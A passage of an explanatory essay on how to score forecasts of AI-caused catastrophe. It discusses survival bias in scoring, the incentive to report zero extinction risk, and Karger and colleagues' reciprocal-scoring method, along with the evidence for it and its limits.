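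Karger and colleagues would avoid the confusion by asking what would happen if the government imposed the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same. This is the question a government wants answered, but no event can resolve it, because the policy will not be imposed immediately.

When a forecast depends on a condition that might hold, organizers can ask many questions and accept that most will be void. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, explains why this need not make forecasters careless. Multiplying a proper score by a constant, such as the chance that the question will count, does not change which answer is best. An organizer could ask whether each of ten studies would hold up if someone repeated it, then repeat only one. Similarly, the two camps could forecast accidents in 20 countries, with and without a testing law, and score whichever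 forecast applied in each. This works only if the forecasts do not influence which countries pass the law.

### The catastrophe nobody could score

With the 2023 medians of 20% for the concerned and 0.12% for the skeptics, survival to 2100 would favor the skeptics by only 1.25 to 1, or 0.22 nats. If the yearly risk is constant, this is about 0.003 nats a year, so ten safe years favor the skeptics by 1.03 to 1. If the concerned instead expect nearly all the danger in the 2030s, survival to 2030 is almost no evidence either way, and survival to 2040 favors the skeptics by nearly the full 1.25 to 1.

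Extinction would favor the concerned camp's forecast by 167 to 1, but nobody would be left to record it. This is a problem because the scoring relies on gains and losses balancing on average. Suppose the concerned camp's 20% is right and a gambler bets £1 on the skeptics' view. The gambler finishes with £1.25 if humanity survives and less than a penny if it does not. The average is 0.8 × £1.2485 + 0.2 × £0.006, or £1, so the bet is fair, but everyone who survives to check the account sees £1.25.

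Every total that anyone reads therefore leans slightly toward low risk. The limit on misleading leads also weakens. The chance of a misleading 20-to-1 lead is at most 1 in 20 across all the ways the century could go. If the concerned are right, there is only an 80% chance that anyone will be left to read the score in 2100, and all the misleading leads might occur in the cases where someone is. For those readers, the limit is 1/20 divided by 0.8, or 1 in 16.

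Survival should still count as evidence, because it is a little more likely on the skeptics' view. A ratio of 1.25 to 1 is small enough that the answer to a single good question about the next few years could outweigh it. But the ratio grows with a camp's estimate of the risk. Survival to 2100 would count by about 100 to 1 against someone who had given a 99% chance of catastrophe.

If nobody would be left to read the score after a catastrophe, forecasters also have less incentive to be honest. Lehmann gives the example of a company that offers to pay an employee, after the quarter ends, for an accurate estimate of its chance of going bankrupt. A bankrupt company can't pay, so the employee should say zero. The log score has the same problem here. Someone who believes the risk is 20%, but cares about the score only if humanity survives, has an expected score of 0.8 × ln(1 − q) for announcing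 a risk of q, which is highest when q is 0%. Metaculus users have joked about this on the site's questions about the end of the world.

One partial solution is to ask about smaller disasters, such as an AI-caused catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, because survivors could score those forecasts. But such disasters are also rare, and organizers would not want to wait for one before scoring forecasters. The other approach is to score forecasters now on something other than the catastrophe.

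### Scoring forecasters on each other's judgments

Intersubjective scoring judges forecasters by how well they predict what other people will say. Reciprocal scoring, the version that Karger and colleagues favor, uses only people with strong forecasting records. The organizer randomly divides them into two teams, and each forecaster tries to predict the other team's median answer, so a forecast about 2100 can be scored within days. Closer predictions win larger prizes.

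A prize for agreeing with other forecasters can still reward honest research. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win only if all three give the same answer. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Any of these answers is stable if all three give it, because anyone who departs from it alone wins nothing. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, and expect that anyone who does it will reach the same answer, their best plan is to do the work too.

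Their mathematical model allows forecasters to care about the truth as well as the prize. Let α be the weight a forecaster puts on being close to the truth, and π the weight on being close to the others' average. With squared penalties, the best forecast is

(α × best guess of the truth + π × best guess of the others' average) / (α + π)

In the model, each forecaster's only information is one piece of private evidence, which is right on average. The number it gives is therefore the forecaster's best guess of both the truth and the others' average, so the forecaster reports it.

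This stops working once the forecasters share some public information. Suppose a published estimate says 100 million deaths, and one forecaster's own research, which is equally reliable, says 500 million. That forecaster's honest forecast is 300 million. The others have seen the published estimate but not this research, so if they answer honestly, their average should be about 200 million, and a forecaster who cares only about the prize should give that number instead. If everyone reasons this way, the expected average falls to 150 million, then 125 million, and eventually to the published 100 million.

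Lehmann describes reciprocal scoring as a group version of a game in which people win by giving matching answers, and such games reward guessing the majority opinion. Someone who recognizes an Iberian lynx in a photograph does better to write "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because more people will write "lynx". Karger and colleagues' remedy is to use large teams that share what they know. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that the whole team misses it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams help with facts that anyone might find, but less with an unusual judgment that others would not accept.

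### The evidence for reciprocal scoring

In the first study in the 2021 paper, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities a few weeks ahead, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the temperature in Sydney. One group could win prizes for accuracy, which the organizers described as a Brier score. A second group could win prizes for matching the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, and a third entered a random draw. The table gives each group's median error, in standard deviations from the third group's average.

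| Group | Error of the middle estimate (lower is better) | Error over the full range of estimates (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did about as well as Brier scoring on the middle estimates and slightly worse on the full range. Both methods clearly beat the random draw. This is good evidence that people try harder when they expect a score, even if the score depends on other people's answers.

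The study is weaker evidence for using the method on extinction. As Lehmann points out, the participants were predicting superforecasters' answers, not those of a team that was predicting theirs in turn, and they may have treated the superforecasters as the best available proxy for the truth. The superforecasters were competing for accuracy on questions that would resolve within weeks, so their answers had to track real events, whereas forecasts about 2100 have no such check.

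The second study, in August 2020, did use two teams, each with about a dozen accurate forecasters. Both teams estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 and how 13 policies or combinations of policies would change that number. They ranked the policies in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.83.

But their median forecasts for deaths were far too low. They expected 280,000 deaths in 2020, when the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but the count had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. They also ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy. Several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders, though the studies did not all define them in the same way. In an anonymous survey, 7 of 19 participants said the beliefs they reported had sometimes differed from their exact beliefs, by about 15% on average.

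Lehmann calls the results of the two studies very promising. But he reviewed more than 25 methods for scoring answers that nobody can verify, and he does not yet recommend any of them for science, policy or business because the evidence is sparse and weak.

### Agreement is not evidence about the world

Karger and colleagues accept that agreement between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions", so reciprocal scores can't replace the missing evidence about catastrophe. Suppose two teams have read the same reports and both put the risk at 1%. Each predicts the other's forecast perfectly and gets the best possible score. They would get the same score if the true risk were 20% and they had read the same reports, so the score has a Bayes factor of 1 between a risk of 1% and a risk of 20%.

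The teams' agreement could be evidence about the risk if their opinions depended on how large the risk really is. To use that evidence, we would need to know how likely the teams would be to say 1% if the risk were high and if it were low. Nobody has a record of past extinctions from which to estimate those probabilities.

Forecasters could also give a full probability distribution for the other team's median, and an organizer could apply the log score. The total would be Bayesian evidence about who understands the other team. Adding it to a camp's total for real events would combine evidence about two different questions.

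Reciprocal scoring is also hard to use between rival camps. Karger and colleagues emphasize that it works only if neither team can guess the other's views from a stereotype. Skeptics and the concerned have published their estimates, so a skeptic can predict "20%" for the other camp without believing it or doing any research. Scoring both camps against a neutral panel doesn't solve this, because the choice of panel can decide the winner. If each camp submits its own estimate and the panel's median is 1%, the skeptics' 0.12% is much closer than the concerned camp's 20%. A panel of AI safety researchers with a median of 15% would reverse the result.

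Reciprocal scoring may still help find people whose long-range forecasts deserve attention. Karger and colleagues would trust such scores only where they reduce noise or bias in the forecasts, or help predict real events. The Forecasting Research Institute is using the bonus questions from its 2022 tournament to test this. It plans to compare accuracy on the questions about 2024, 2030 and 2050, so the first longer-range result is still four years away.
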